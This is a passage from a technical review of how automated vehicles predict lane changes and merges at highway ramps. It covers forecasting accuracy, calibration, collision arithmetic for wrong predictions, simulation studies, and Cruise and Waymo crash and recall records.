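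| History | 1 s ahead | 2 s ahead | 2.5 s ahead | 3 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 97.8% | 95.9% | 89.6% | 77.9% |
| 2 s | 98.9% | 88.3% | 74.9% | 62.9% |

With two seconds of history, the network's headline accuracy was 98.0%, but its predictions three seconds ahead were wrong more than a third of the time. With one second of history, its accuracy averaged 93% over the six times tested, from 0.5 to 3 seconds ahead, but its error rate at three seconds was 22%.

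A longer history made Gao and colleagues' early forecasts worse, whereas it helped on exiD. Their result may reflect how they labeled the training data more than the value of a long history. They marked samples as lane changes only from one second before the vehicle's heading began to turn. A two-second history ending three seconds before the crossing may therefore contain only ordinary driving, which the network had learned to classify as lane keeping.

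The studies also measure warning time between different events. Shi and colleagues measure it to the start of the sideways drift, which can come a few seconds before the crossing. Abouras and Elias predict the manoeuvre a fixed time ahead. In their timings of 40 lane changes by experienced drivers on empty roads, the manoeuvres lasted two to six seconds. With one second's notice, many such manoeuvres would already be under way. Abouras and Elias's two-second forecast would leave the planner less than one second, because the network needs about one second to run.

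A warning also has to last. A model can appear to detect a lane change early because its output briefly rose above the threshold and then dropped back. Kılınç and colleagues therefore separately counted the lane changes for which the correct warning held until the vehicle crossed the lane line. On highD, using even 0.2 seconds of recent measurements in their filter considerably increased the share of lane changes with a steady warning over the final second. Scoring only the first detection would have missed most of this improvement.

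### Other countries and shorter ramps

The German scores may overstate accuracy on roads elsewhere. In *Lane Change Intention Prediction of two distinct Populations using a Transformer* (2025), De Cristofaro, Lex and colleagues trained one network on exiD and another on drone recordings from five highway sites in Hong Kong. Each network used one second of history to predict lane changes up to four seconds ahead. Hong Kong drives on the left, so the researchers mirrored the data. They also trained a third network on both datasets.

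| Training data | Accuracy in Germany | Accuracy in Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 85.4% | 71.9% |
| Hong Kong | 82.0% | 75.6% |
| Both | 86.3% | 76.0% |

The drop from 85.4% to 71.9% that De Cristofaro and colleagues emphasise compares results from different test sets. Hong Kong traffic was harder to predict even for the network trained there. On the same test set, the network trained in the other country scored 3.5 to 3.7 percentage points lower than the one trained locally.

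Speed differences don't fully explain that loss. When De Cristofaro and colleagues kept only vehicles travelling at 20 to 30 m/s, networks trained in the other country still scored 7.4 points lower in Germany and 0.8 lower in Hong Kong. Part of the loss may come from testing networks at sites they hadn't seen. The researchers don't describe separating training and test data by site, so each network had probably seen its home sites during training. Training on both datasets recovered the loss, but it also gave the network about twice as much data.

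De Cristofaro and colleagues made no predictions for vehicles wholly or partly on a ramp, and they left out bends with a radius below 1,000 m. Their figures therefore cover vehicles in the through lanes near ramps, not merging cars. Even these through-lane vehicles may be harder to predict than vehicles on straight road. Kılınç and colleagues report that a network of the same design scored 92.5% on highD at four seconds, although it may have used a longer history as input.

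Models that predict positions can lose much more accuracy when used in another country. Adjusting Laughter's US-trained merge-zone network with data from one Chinese site cut its error at a second Chinese site by about three-quarters for predictions three seconds ahead. The first site had ten lanes and the second had five, so the improvement carried over to a different layout. But researchers also recorded the US and Chinese traffic differently, so the original error doesn't reflect differences in driving alone.

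A model tested on exiD may also have much less history to work with on a short ramp. The tree-based models worked best on exiD with six seconds of history, during which a car at 90 km/h covers 150 m. The four exiD entrances that Li and colleagues mapped have lanes of 160 to 220 m, long enough to fit that distance. On a 100 m lane, the ego vehicle would have to start tracking the car well before it reached the lane, when roadside trees or barriers may hide it.

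### Calibration at ramps

A model whose probabilities are reliable on straight road can be very inaccurate at a ramp. Suppose the ratio of manoeuvres on the straight road is 81:1:1, and the model gives a car a 10% chance of changing lanes. At a ramp with a ratio of 8:1:1, lane changes are about ten times as common relative to lane keeping. If the cues are equally informative in both places, the odds of a lane change rise from 0.11 to 1.1, and the true chance is 53%. A planner using the 10% figure would leave far too little room for the car to change lanes.

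The cues are unlikely to be equally informative, so correcting for the base rate wouldn't be enough. Developers would need to compare predicted and actual frequencies on ramp data, preferably from sites not used for training. The calibration results of Kılınç and colleagues don't provide this comparison, because they come only from highD. Shi and colleagues name calibrated uncertainty as future work.

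### From drones to onboard sensors

All these recordings come from drones or fixed cameras, so the scores don't reflect the errors of a moving vehicle's sensors. Vehicle positions in the highD recordings are accurate to within 10 cm. Suppose an onboard sensor also had a typical error of 10 cm, independent from one measurement to the next. A sideways speed calculated from two positions 0.2 seconds apart would then have a typical error of 0.7 m/s, more than the 0.5 m/s drift of an ordinary lane change. Using positions one second apart would reduce the error to 0.14 m/s, but the estimate would respond more slowly. Tracking software can do better by combining many measurements, but there is still a trade-off between accuracy and response time.

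Kılınç and colleagues found that their filter lost little accuracy when neighbouring vehicles were missing from the data. But they deleted the vehicles at random, either frame by frame or in gaps averaging one second, whereas a truck at a ramp can hide a merging car from the ego vehicle for several seconds.

Gao and colleagues ran their network in a driving simulator. With one second of history, it was right 96.2% of the time when the lane change was 1.5 to 2 seconds away, and 75.2% when it was 3 to 3.5 seconds away. These figures are close to those from the highway recordings. The test shows that the network can work in a running simulation, but not how well it would work with real cameras or radar.

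### Manoeuvres left out of the tests

Researchers also remove some difficult manoeuvres before testing. Shi and colleagues discard samples with more than one lane change within the prediction horizon. In their earlier paper, they dropped tracks with both a left and a right change in that time. Filtering gives each sample a single correct answer, but it also excludes drivers who cross two lanes in three seconds to reach an exit, a manoeuvre that is particularly important for an ego vehicle in the right-hand lane to anticipate.

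De Cristofaro and colleagues removed seven samples by hand because the vehicles changed lanes rapidly or wavered around the lane line. Removing so few samples can hardly affect their scores, but six of the seven came from exiD.

Aborted merges can be labelled as lane keeping. Under Shi and colleagues' rule, a lane change is complete only when the vehicle is fully in the new lane and doesn't drift back for one second. A driver who starts to merge, finds that the lag driver won't yield and returns to the acceleration lane would count as keeping the lane, and a prediction of the attempt would count as a false alarm. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their three classes don't fully capture aborted or successive lane changes. When Abouras and Elias looked at individual failures, they found vehicles moving noticeably towards a lane change that had not happened by the forecast time, so some of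 those errors could be useful warnings.

Shi and colleagues exclude vehicles without enough earlier data, which removes more cases. With a six-second history, a car travelling at 25 m/s covers 150 m of the roughly 420 m in view before the model can make its first prediction, so the test can't include merges in those first 150 m.

Leaving out difficult cases may barely change the overall score. Suppose a forecaster catches 850 of 1,000 ordinary lane changes but would catch only 20 of another 50 difficult ones that the researchers left out. Including those 50 would lower its recall from 85% to 83%, even though it would miss 60% of them.

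## How does a wrong prediction lead to a collision?

A wrong forecast can cause a crash only by changing what the ego vehicle does. If the planner would have chosen the same speed and path with a correct forecast, the error has no effect. *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues, 2022) notes that some forecast errors barely affect later decisions, while others can be fatal. Failing to predict that a fast car 150 m ahead will merge is the same kind of mistake as failing to predict it for a slow car 20 m ahead, but only the second requires the planner to act quickly.

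### Errors and the collisions they tend to cause

| Error | What the planner does | Most likely collision |
|---|---|---|
| Missed merge | Keeps its speed towards the space the car is entering | The ego vehicle hits the car's rear, or its side if they are nearly level |
| Late recognition | Brakes late and hard | The same at a lower speed, or a follower hits the ego vehicle from behind |
| False merge alarm | Brakes for a car that stays in its lane | A follower hits the ego vehicle from behind |
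| Wrong gap or order | Makes room ahead when the car is going behind, or the reverse | The vehicles' sides touch |
| Unexpected exit | Keeps its speed while a car slows for the ramp or cuts across to it | The ego vehicle hits the car's rear or side |
| Late return from an exit lane | Speeds up into the space the car has left | The ego vehicle hits the car's rear or side |
| Lag vehicle wrongly expected to yield | Merges into a closing gap | The lag vehicle hits the ego vehicle's rear or side |

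These pairings follow from the geometry of each manoeuvre, not from crash statistics. When the ego vehicle fails to predict a merge, the type of collision depends on timing. The ego vehicle hits the merging car's rear if that car is fully in the lane before the gap closes. If the gap closes first, they collide side by side. The likely type can also change during a single manoeuvre. *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (2025) analyses a cut-in between a car and an articulated truck, using a version of time to collision that also covers sideways movement. This measure first indicated a rear-end collision between the car and the semitrailer, then a sideswipe.

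When the car directly ahead exits unexpectedly, the danger is usually small because the planner responds to its braking, whatever the reason. A driver who cuts across from the left to reach the ramp is more dangerous, because the ego vehicle has not predicted that the car will enter its lane, and the car may be braking as it crosses.

The later a driver returns from an exit lane, the more dangerous the return becomes. Suppose a car 30 m ahead, at the ego vehicle's speed, moves into an exit lane and slows at 1.5 m/s², while the ego vehicle accelerates at 1 m/s² into the free space. If the driver swerves back after two seconds, the gap is 25 m and closing at 5 m/s, so braking at 0.5 m/s² is enough. After four seconds, the gap is 10 m and closing at 10 m/s, so the ego vehicle has to brake at 5 m/s² immediately.

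### A missed merge in numbers

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) beside an entrance, and its forecaster predicts that a car on the acceleration lane will stay there. The car instead enters the ego vehicle's lane 20 m ahead at 22 m/s, so the gap closes at 8 m/s. If the ego vehicle starts braking after a delay of *t* seconds, it has 20 − 8*t* metres in which to lose the extra 8 m/s. The steady braking it needs is

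*b* = 8² / (2(20 − 8*t*)).

| Delay | Gap left | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m | 1.6 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 16 m | 2.0 m/s² |
| 1 s | 12 m | 2.7 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 8 m | 4.0 m/s² |
| 2 s | 4 m | 8.0 m/s² |
| 2.5 s | 0 m | Contact |

*The Safety Shell* (2023), a simulation study of backup systems for automated vehicles, uses 8 m/s² as the braking limit and 3.5 to 4.5 m/s² for milder interventions. By that standard, a 1.5-second delay requires firm braking and a two-second delay requires maximum braking.

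The last half second before that limit matters most because the braking needed is inversely proportional to the remaining gap. Each half second of delay shortens the gap by 4 m. The first reduces it from 20 m to 16 m, which raises the braking needed by only 0.4 m/s². Between 1.5 and 2 seconds, the gap shrinks from 8 m to 4 m, so the braking needed doubles.

If the ego vehicle waits more than two seconds to brake, it can reduce the impact speed but can't avoid the collision. If it starts braking at 8 m/s² after 2.25 seconds, it is 2 m from the car and hits it at a relative speed of 5.7 m/s (20 km/h), about 70% of the original closing speed.

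The delay includes the time to recognise the merge, compute a new plan and build up brake pressure. The formula also allows the gap between the cars to shrink to zero. Keeping a 2 m gap would move the last moment to start braking from 2.0 to 1.75 seconds.

An earlier forecast helps only modestly if the rest of the system is fast. If the ego vehicle starts braking one second before the car enters, the required deceleration falls from 1.6 to 1.1 m/s². In this example, anticipation helps mainly by keeping the delay from reaching 1.5 or 2 seconds.

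The outcome depends heavily on the closing speed *v* and the braking *b* that the road surface allows. The latest moment to start braking is

gap / *v* − *v* / (2*b*).

The first term is the time to collision, and the second is the time the car needs in reserve for braking. The table uses the same 20 m gap, with an assumed braking limit of 8 m/s² on a dry road and 5 m/s² on a wet one.

| Closing speed | Braking needed at once | After 1 s | Latest start, dry | Latest start, wet | Contact without braking |
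|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 0.4 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² | 4.8 s | 4.6 s | 5.0 s |
| 8 m/s | 1.6 m/s² | 2.7 m/s² | 2.0 s | 1.7 s | 2.5 s |
| 12 m/s | 3.6 m/s² | 9.0 m/s² | 0.9 s | 0.5 s | 1.7 s |

A truck entering the highway at 65 km/h could produce a closing speed of 12 m/s. A one-second delay is harmless at a closing speed of 4 m/s but makes a collision unavoidable at 12 m/s, even on a dry road. Rain hardly matters in the slowest case but removes about half the available time in the fastest.

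These figures assume the other car holds its speed. If it is crossing to an exit and brakes at 2 m/s² as soon as it enters the lane, a one-second delay raises the braking needed to 6.5 m/s², unless the other car leaves the lane first.

### Late recognition in tests

*Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction* (Manzour, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a car comes up behind a slower vehicle and moves into the ego vehicle's lane. The reactive version of the ego vehicle did not respond to the car until it had entered the lane. It started braking 0.97 seconds before the collision and reached a deceleration of 6.4 m/s² before the impact.

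Two other versions used a forecast that came about 2.5 seconds before the car crossed the lane marking. Both began responding about 3.5 seconds before the time when the reactive version crashed, and neither collided. One braked at up to 4.4 m/s². The other moved into an empty lane and never decelerated at more than 0.6 m/s². Manzour and colleagues ran each version three times and report one representative run of each, so the test demonstrates how the delay causes a crash but doesn't provide a collision rate. A reactive system that responded to the car's first sideways movement would also have done better than one that waited for the car to enter the lane.

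*Testing predictive automated driving systems* (Izquierdo Gonzalo, Salinas Maldonado and colleagues, 2022) describes cut-in tests on a French test track. A dummy car travelling at 10 km/h moved into the lane of an automated car travelling at 50 km/h. The 40 km/h (11 m/s) difference represented a car merging at 80 km/h into highway traffic at 120 km/h. In the hardest version, the cars would have collided before the dummy finished its lane change if the automated car had not reacted.

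In one such test, the learned forecaster recognised the lane change after 0.5 seconds, while a *Kalman filter*, a standard method of tracking and extrapolating movement, took 1.2 seconds. At 11 m/s, the 0.7-second difference amounts to nearly 8 m of gap. The forecaster averaged 0.77 seconds and the Kalman filter 1.56 seconds, compared with about 1.08 seconds for human drivers in earlier research. According to the track's operator, the car with the learned forecaster was the only one it had tested that avoided every collision in the hardest version of the test. The other cars came from different manufacturers and may have had different sensors and controls, so the forecaster may not explain the whole difference.

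Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues also warn that the dummies move in a rigid, linear way that makes them easy to predict. The lower speeds are a fair substitute for highway speeds when testing braking, because stopping distances relative to the other car depend mainly on the speed difference. They are less suitable for testing steering, because a car handles differently at 120 km/h.

Perception failures can also delay braking and lead to collisions. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated a car following another on a highway and temporarily hid the lead vehicle from the following car's perception system. When the lead vehicle was missing for more than 0.4 seconds, emergency braking started 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. The controller treated the vehicle as newly detected when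 it reappeared. A planner that drops a predicted merge and has to start again when the other car moves could lose time in the same way.

### A false merge alarm in numbers

Deliberate caution can cause false alarms. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) tested a safety measure that assumes other drivers will make the most dangerous move available. When a vehicle changed into the lane next to the monitored car, the measure raised a false alarm because it predicted that the vehicle would continue into the monitored car's lane, which it did not. The same could happen at a ramp when the monitored car is in the middle lane and another car merges into the right-hand lane.

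Suppose the ego vehicle responds to a false alarm by braking at 4 m/s² for 1.5 seconds, which slows it from 30 to 24 m/s. The driver behind, also travelling at 30 m/s, reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes in the same way. The gap shrinks by 4.5 m before the follower starts to brake and by another 4.5 m while it slows to 24 m/s. To avoid a collision, the follower therefore needs a gap of 9 m, which at 30 m/s is a *headway* (the time to cover the gap) of 0.3 seconds.

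When both drivers brake in the same way, the gap between them shrinks by the drop in speed multiplied by the follower's reaction time. If the speed drops by 6 m/s, one more second of inattention increases the gap lost from 9 m to 15 m.

| Ego vehicle's braking | Follower reacts after | Gap lost | Headway needed at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² for 1.5 s | 1.5 s | 9 m | 0.3 s |
| 4 m/s² for 1.5 s | 2.5 s | 15 m | 0.5 s |
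| 8 m/s² for 1.5 s | 1.5 s | 18 m | 0.6 s |
| 8 m/s² for 1.5 s | 2.5 s | 30 m | 1.0 s |

A false alarm that triggers moderate braking therefore causes a crash only if the follower is very close or very inattentive. An emergency stop can cause one even when the follower is much farther back or more attentive. Cancelling the alarm quickly greatly reduces the risk, because half a second of braking at 4 m/s² shortens the gap by only 3 m if the follower reacts normally.

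The equal-braking assumption fails when the follower is a truck. If the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² for 1.5 seconds and a truck driver reacts after 1.5 seconds but can only brake at 5 m/s², the truck needs a gap of 23 m instead of 18 m to avoid a collision. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) simulated a related case in which a car cuts in and the lead vehicle then brakes hard. Automatic emergency braking worked on every vehicle behind the lead vehicle, but a truck with weaker brakes still collided.

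How hard a car brakes in a false alarm depends on whether it can plan a path around the supposed obstacle. *The Safety Shell* tested five designs with a "ghost", a pedestrian that the system detects although nobody is there. When the ghost stood in the lane ahead, two designs braked at 8 m/s² on average. The other three could plan a path around it and braked at no more than 0.6 m/s². A ghost pedestrian is a perception error, and a falsely predicted merge may cause milder braking because the other vehicle is moving at close to highway speed.

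### When the ego vehicle is merging

*Learning-Aided Warmstart of Model Predictive Control in Uncertain Fast-Changing Traffic* (2023) explains that when a vehicle merges, each gap between highway vehicles is a separate possible solution for its planner. A slight change in another vehicle's predicted acceleration may shift the best plan from merging in front of that vehicle to merging behind it. After three seconds, an acceleration error of 1 m/s² moves the predicted position by 4.5 m, about the length of a car.

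If the forecast keeps changing, a merging ego vehicle may speed up to go ahead of the highway vehicle, then slow down to go behind it, and reach the end of the lane still beside it. When the ego vehicle is on the highway, it may slow to let a merging car in ahead while that car's driver slows to go behind, so the two stay side by side as the merging lane runs out.

Wrongly predicting that the lag driver will yield is more dangerous because the planner commits to the gap. Suppose the ego vehicle merges 10 m ahead of a lag vehicle that is 5 m/s faster, and accelerates at 1 m/s². If the lag driver slows at 1.5 m/s², as predicted, the speeds match after two seconds with 5 m left between the vehicles. If the lag driver holds speed, the lag vehicle hits the ego vehicle after 2.8 seconds. The closing speed is then only 2.2 m/s, but both vehicles are moving at highway speed.

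When the ego vehicle decides whether to enter the lane, a lag vehicle that will yield can look identical to one that won't. Yielding shows only gradually in the lag vehicle's speed, so the ego vehicle may be partly in the lane before the difference is clear.

Hesitation can cause a collision, just as overconfidence can. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) tested merging in Autoware, an open-source driving system. In some tests, Autoware started from a standstill as another vehicle reached the merge point, and hit that vehicle's side. In others, it stopped at the merge point and was hit in the side by an arriving vehicle that had too little room to brake. When it slowed down while passing the merge point, the arriving vehicle hit it from behind. In several of these cases, Autoware could have merged safely by accelerating enough. The tests recorded only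 Autoware's behavior, so the planner may have caused these collisions rather than a wrong forecast.

### What happens when researchers inject the error

To measure how often a wrong prediction causes a collision, researchers would have to give a planner a known error about another driver's intent, let the scene play out and count the crashes. Few studies have done this for merging.

The closest example is the simulation in *The Safety Shell*, where a stationary obstacle blocks the lane beside the ego vehicle, so the driver in that lane must stop or swerve into the ego vehicle's path. This resembles the end of an acceleration lane. The driver merges, but the forecast is that the vehicle will slow to a stop. The test covered 18 target speeds, from 8 to 25 m/s (29 to 90 km/h).

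With no backup, the ego vehicle crashed in 78% of runs (14 of the 18 speeds). When a second, independent system with a correct forecast checked the plan, there were no collisions. When the second system made the same mistake as the first, designs that relied on only two systems crashed in 72% of runs. Designs with a third, correct system had no collisions.

The 78% comes from a scene the researchers chose in which the error mattered, and they varied only the speed. The forecast also stayed wrong for the whole simulation, even as the car merged, whereas a real forecaster updates several times a second. The figure therefore doesn't measure the chance that a missed merge causes a crash on the road. It is better evidence about backups, because it shows that a backup is of little use if it is wrong in the same cases as the main forecast.

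*Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior* (Kruse, Yel and colleagues, 2022) tests the opposite case, in which the ego vehicle merges onto a freeway. The ego vehicle and the lag vehicle start at speeds that would bring them to the merge point together. The simulated lag driver either always yields or never does, with 250 trials of each. The table shows how often the merge led to "hard braking".

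| Planner's assumption about the lag driver | Lag driver yields | Lag driver does not yield |
|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 0.4% | 65.2% |
| Never yields | 0% | 0% |
| Learned from the lag vehicle's movement | 0% | 0% |

Wrongly predicting that the driver would yield caused hard braking in about two-thirds of trials. The opposite error caused none, and it didn't slow the merge because the planner accelerated into the space ahead of the lag vehicle. That result depends on the ego vehicle starting slightly in front. In denser traffic, or with less lane left, a planner that never predicted yielding could get stuck on the ramp.

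"Hard braking" here means that the two vehicles came within 15 m of each other, which Kruse and colleagues treat as a sign that someone would have had to brake abruptly. The hard-braking rate is not a collision rate. The planner could change its acceleration by no more than 0.6 m/s² each second. From a steady speed, it could therefore gain or lose only 1.2 m/s in two seconds, so it had little chance to recover from a wrong assumption.

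In the simulated ramp merges by Mustafa and colleagues described earlier, the planners that overestimated the chance that the approaching driver would yield crashed most often. All the planners used the same penalty for predicted collision risk, but the optimistic forecasts made the calculated risk too low for the penalty to take effect. The more cautious planner, whose forecasts did not account for the ego vehicle's plan, left about twice as much distance after merging (14.8 m against about 7 m) and took three seconds longer than the best planner, yet still crashed in some runs. The researchers could not control the size of these errors because they arose from the forecasting method.

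Other studies measure only part of the sequence from wrong prediction to collision. *Interaction-Aware Behavior Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Validated with Real Traffic Data* (2021) tested a merging planner on 200 scenes from real traffic. The planner found a collision-free path in 190 of them, a worse result than in simulation. Its forecasts of the other cars were off by an average of 0.9 m in position and 1.8 m/s in speed. The test did not vary those errors, so it can't show how many of the ten failures they caused.

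In *Human-Based Risk Model for Improved Driver Support in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, Puphal, Flade and colleagues (2024) introduce wrong beliefs about intent, including in scenes where a bicycle or pedestrian cuts in. But the beliefs belong to a human driver, and the researchers measure how early a warning system could respond, not how many crashes follow. *Closing the Loop* (2025) pairs several forecasting models with several planners in simulation to test whether better forecasts improve driving. Because it compares whole models, each with its own mix of errors, it doesn't isolate the effect of failing to predict a merge.

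A study that varied the type, size and duration of the error at highway speed would fill this gap. It would also need simulated drivers who react realistically, since their reactions partly determine whether an error ends in a crash.

### Why most errors cause no crash

Many merges that a driver or system fails to predict need almost no response. *An Accelerated Testing Approach for Automated Vehicles with Background Traffic* (2017) identified 403,581 lane changes in three years of driving by 98 cars in the United States, and used only the 173,692 (43%) in which the gap to the car ahead was closing. In most of the others, the car moving in was presumably at least as fast as the one behind, so a driver who failed to expect it could have carried on. The data cover lane changes in general, and the share of closing gaps is probably higher at ramps, where vehicles often enter more slowly than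 the traffic.

Automatic emergency braking may still prevent a crash. It responds to a measured obstacle in the car's path, so it can work even when the prediction is wrong. If braking starts when the time to collision is *τ* seconds and the closing speed is *v*, the car must brake at *v* / (2*τ*). With one second left, it must brake at 4 m/s² if the closing speed is 8 m/s and at 6 m/s² if it is 12 m/s. Both are possible on a dry road, but 6 m/s² exceeds the 5 m/s² assumed for a wet one. If another car cuts in so close that less than half a second remains, even 8 m/s² is not enough at either speed.

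The other driver can also prevent the collision. In the missed-merge example, a two-second delay required braking at 8 m/s². If the merging car accelerates at 1 m/s² from the moment it enters, the same delay leaves a gap of 6 m closing at 6 m/s, and the ego vehicle needs to brake at only 2 m/s². In the trials by Kruse and colleagues, the planner that always predicted the lag driver would yield almost never had problems when the driver did yield. A poor forecaster can look safe for a long time because human drivers compensate for its mistakes.

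The ego vehicle can also avoid a collision by moving into an empty adjacent lane, but mainly when it recognises the problem early. Moving 2 m sideways at 3 m/s² takes about 1.2 seconds, whatever the closing speed. Full braking on a dry road can start as late as 0.5 seconds before contact at a closing speed of 8 m/s, or 0.75 seconds at 12 m/s, so braking is the better option in the last second. At a busy entrance, the adjacent lane may also be occupied, and a hurried swerve could cause a sideswipe instead of a rear-end collision.

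A crash happens only if all these protections fail. Suppose that 430 of 1,000 missed merges involve a closing gap, and that the planner reacts too late in one-tenth of those, or 43. If emergency braking then prevents a crash in nine-tenths of those 43 cases and the other driver prevents half of the rest, about two crashes remain. All of these proportions are invented except the 43% share of closing gaps.

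The calculation also assumes that the protections fail independently, which is doubtful. A truck that hides a merging car from the forecaster may hide it from the emergency braking system too. If, for that reason, emergency braking prevented only half of the 43 crashes, about 11 would remain instead of two.

Forecasts may also be least accurate when a collision is close. In *Risk-Aware Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Under Safety-Critical Scenarios*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested MTR, a leading forecaster that predicts six paths per vehicle. All six missed the vehicle's actual path in 12% of cases in ordinary traffic and in 36% of cases in scenes close to a collision. The researchers argue that public datasets leave out dangerous scenes, so models trained on them predict that other drivers will be "friendlier" than they sometimes are. The size of the difference is uncertain because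 the two figures come from different data. The dangerous scenes were recorded in a driving simulator, and the researchers retrained MTR on them. Still, a forecaster's average error rate could greatly understate how often it fails when a driver forces a merge.

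## Have automated vehicles crashed because they misjudged another driver?

At least one has. In 2022 Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, reported a crash at a city intersection in which its car's software had predicted that an oncoming driver would turn right, but the driver went straight. None of the filings described below reports a similar error at a highway merge, but driverless cars have covered far fewer miles on highways than on city streets, and public crash reports rarely include what a car's software had predicted.

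### How often human drivers crash at ramps

Ramps are a common place for human drivers to crash. *Factors Influencing the Severity of Crashes Near Exit Ramps in North Carolina* (Haule, Ali and Kitali, 2021) cites research finding that about a fifth of US interstate crashes happen at interchanges, which make up less than 5% of freeway mileage. A mile of road at an interchange has roughly five times as many crashes as a mile elsewhere, though some of that difference may come from heavier traffic.

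Mental Floss reports that in a 2004 study of 1,150 crashes in northern Virginia, roughly half of the at-fault drivers were exiting the highway and about 36% were entering it. The entering drivers' crashes were mostly rear-end collisions and sideswipes.

Haule and colleagues analysed 3,541 crashes at the start of exit ramps in North Carolina. Rear-end collisions made up 48%, single-vehicle crashes 29%, sideswipes 16% and angled collisions 6%. About 30% of the rear-end collisions caused a known or possible injury, compared with 16% of the sideswipes. A planner that fails to predict that a car will slow for an exit therefore risks a rear-end collision, which is more common and more harmful than a sideswipe.

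The most detailed figures for freeways as a whole come from Waymo, the robotaxi company. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) used 2023 police data from five urban areas in Arizona, California, Georgia and Texas to calculate how often human drivers crash. Human-driven cars were in 0.7 injury crashes per million freeway miles in Phoenix and 2.4 in Atlanta. The table shows how the mix of crash types changed with severity.

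| Crash type on freeways | Share of police-reported crashes | Share of fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of one vehicle hits rear of another | 45–53% | 9–23% |
| Lateral, between vehicles | 20–35% | 8–21% |
| Single vehicle | 6–12% | 21–26% |

Merging collisions should fall mostly into the first two groups, but Scanlon and colleagues don't separate ramps from the rest of the freeway. The lateral group therefore probably also includes collisions during lane changes far from any entrance.

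All five researchers work for Waymo, which has an interest in the standard others use to judge its cars. They used public data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. They also warn against comparing a robotaxi's freeway record with an average for all roads, which would favor Waymo. Human drivers had 1.7 to 2.8 times as many injury crashes per mile on surface streets as on freeways, so the comparison would make the robotaxi look too safe.

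### Crashes and recalls linked to wrong forecasts

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), filed with the US road-safety agency NHTSA, describes a crash on 3 June 2022. A driverless Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic as another car approached at about 40 mph (64 km/h) in a lane for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. Cruise's software predicted that the other car would turn right, directly into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard partway through the turn to avoid a severe frontal collision. The other driver instead left the right-turn lane, went straight through the intersection and hit the Cruise car's right rear side.

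The police found the other driver most at fault, for speeding in a turn-only lane. Cruise argued that it was reasonable to predict a right turn from that lane, but it also concluded that its updated software would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision.

Cruise said this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of the same kind. With only one event, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between one in 22,000 and one in 5 million. The count also excludes cases where the software mispredicted an oncoming driver but no crash followed.

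The most similar case at a ramp is a driver who enters an exit lane and then moves back onto the highway late. In both cases, the lane usually indicates where the driver is going, and the danger comes from the few drivers who go elsewhere.

Two later recalls concerned predictions about vehicles that bend in the middle or are being towed. In April 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 300 vehicles because it could mispredict the movement of articulated buses and tractor-trailers, according to *Ads software error may cause crash* (2023), a copy of the federal record. In February 2024, Waymo recalled 444 of its driving systems because they could mispredict the movement of a towed vehicle, according to *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024), NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall. Neither summary describes a crash that exposed the defect.

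Trailers and towed cars are hard to predict because they follow the vehicle in front instead of steering themselves, so the direction they face can be misleading. The same difficulty arises at ramps. If a 16 m truck moves into an exit lane at 25 m/s and its rear follows the path of its front, the rear crosses the lane line about 0.6 seconds after the front. In a queue moving at 5 m/s, the delay is 3.2 seconds, so a system that tracked only the cab would predict a clear through lane about three seconds too early.

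In all three cases, the company had updated its software before it reported the recall. Cruise released the first update on 6 July 2022 and filed its report on 26 August. A robotaxi recall of this kind therefore documents an error the company has already addressed and doesn't mean that the cars stopped running.

The three filings concern robotaxis on city streets. When Scanlon and colleagues wrote their paper in 2025, no company ran a commercial robotaxi service on freeways. The filings show that deployed forecasters can get a driver's lane or a vehicle's shape wrong, and both errors can happen at a ramp. They don't show how often a forecaster would miss a merge at 110 km/h.

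### Unnecessary braking

The best-documented false alarms also come from Cruise. In December 2022, NHTSA began investigating reports that Cruise cars braked too hard or became stuck in traffic. NHTSA's closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2024), reports 7,632 hard-braking events. The agency found that Cruise cars had contributed to ten crashes involving hard braking. Four of those crashes injured people, and all four involved a *vulnerable road user*, meaning someone not enclosed in a vehicle, such as a pedestrian or cyclist.

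That is about one crash for every 760 events. NHTSA identified the events by thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, whether or not the car had a good reason to brake, so this ratio isn't the risk of a crash from a false alarm. Some of the braking may have prevented a collision.

Cruise issued a recall on 9 August 2024, and NHTSA closed the investigation 11 days later. The recall names three possible causes of unexpected braking:

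- The software mispredicted the immediate path of a road user following closely behind.
- The sensors became less precise because that road user was so close.
- The car responded wrongly to a supposed risk ahead.

Only the first cause is plainly a prediction error, although mispredicting a vehicle ahead could also lead to the third. NHTSA's summary doesn't break down the ten crashes by cause. According to the summary, Cruise presented data showing fewer hard-braking incidents after the software updates, which the company said included better prediction.

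A false alarm can shorten the gap to the following vehicle much more at highway speed than at low speed. If both vehicles brake equally hard and the following driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, as in the earlier example, an unnecessary stop from 11 m/s (40 km/h) shortens the gap by up to 16.5 m, and one from 30 m/s by up to 45 m. Highway drivers often leave more room, but the ten Cruise crashes are still weak evidence of what the same number of false alarms would cause near a busy highway entrance.

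### Who hit whom

In most reported robotaxi crashes, another road user hits the robotaxi. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers 736 crashes of highly automated vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024. It classes 159 of them as serious enough that a reasonable person might have reported them to the police. The automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in 22 of those 159 crashes (14%) and the likely main contributor in 23.

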